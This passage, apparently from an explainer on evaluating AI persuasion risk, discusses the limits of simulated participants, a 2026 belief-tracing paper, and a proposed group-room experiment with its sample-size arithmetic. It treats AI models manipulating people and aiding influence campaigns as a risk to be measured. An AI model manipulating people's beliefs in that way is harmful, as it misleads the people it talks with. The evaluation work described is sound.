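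Doudkin and colleagues also used 15,000 simulated participants to choose four of their seven persuasion strategies. In real people, those four produced only a few small effects. One of the dropped strategies was giving scientific information, although facts and evidence changed people's minds most in the *Levers* study. The two studies covered different topics, so the dropped strategy might have failed too, but the researchers ruled it out based on the simulation without testing it on real people.

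Better simulations may be possible. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) uses a probability model to update a simulated person's beliefs during a conversation. A language model scored the behaviour of these simulated people 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and 65 for an ordinary simulation. But a simulated person can seem human-like to an AI judge and still react to arguments differently from real people.

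For now, simulated participants are most useful for finding faults in a protocol, checking how often a model refuses, and reducing a long list of prompts to a short one. Evaluators should also test a few of the rejected prompts, chosen at random, on people to see whether the simulation is discarding the best ones. Decisions about whether to release a model should be based on results from human participants.

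### What testing one person at a time misses

Even a large human study of this kind puts each participant alone with a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments only partly address the manipulation of groups and don't cover people who use AI to write material for an influence campaign. Anna never sees whether her neighbours have signed the petition, but if hundreds of fake accounts made it look popular, she might sign without talking with a model.

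Evaluations could easily add a question asking each participant what percentage of the others they expect to sign the petition, since a model could help people coordinate by raising that estimate. The question should come after the petition task so that it doesn't influence the participant's decision.

A fuller test would put people in online rooms of 20, where they could see each other's posts and a running count of signatures. In half the rooms, some members would talk with a persuasive model beforehand. The evaluator would then compare signing rates between the two sets of rooms, counting only members who had not talked with the model, to measure the influence that the others passed on.

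Because people in the same room influence each other, 20 of them provide less information than 20 people on their own. The number of people needed is multiplied by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people per room whose answers the evaluator counts, and ρ is the share of the variation in signing that comes from differences between rooms. If 10 people in each room have not talked with the model and ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. Each group then needs about 1,580 of these people instead of 1,090, in 158 rooms. Including the other 10 members of each room, the experiment would need about 6,300 people in all.

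People in such rooms would still be strangers who meet for an hour, with no shared history and no reputation in the group to lose. The test would therefore probably understate how easily a hostile claim spreads through a community whose members know each other.
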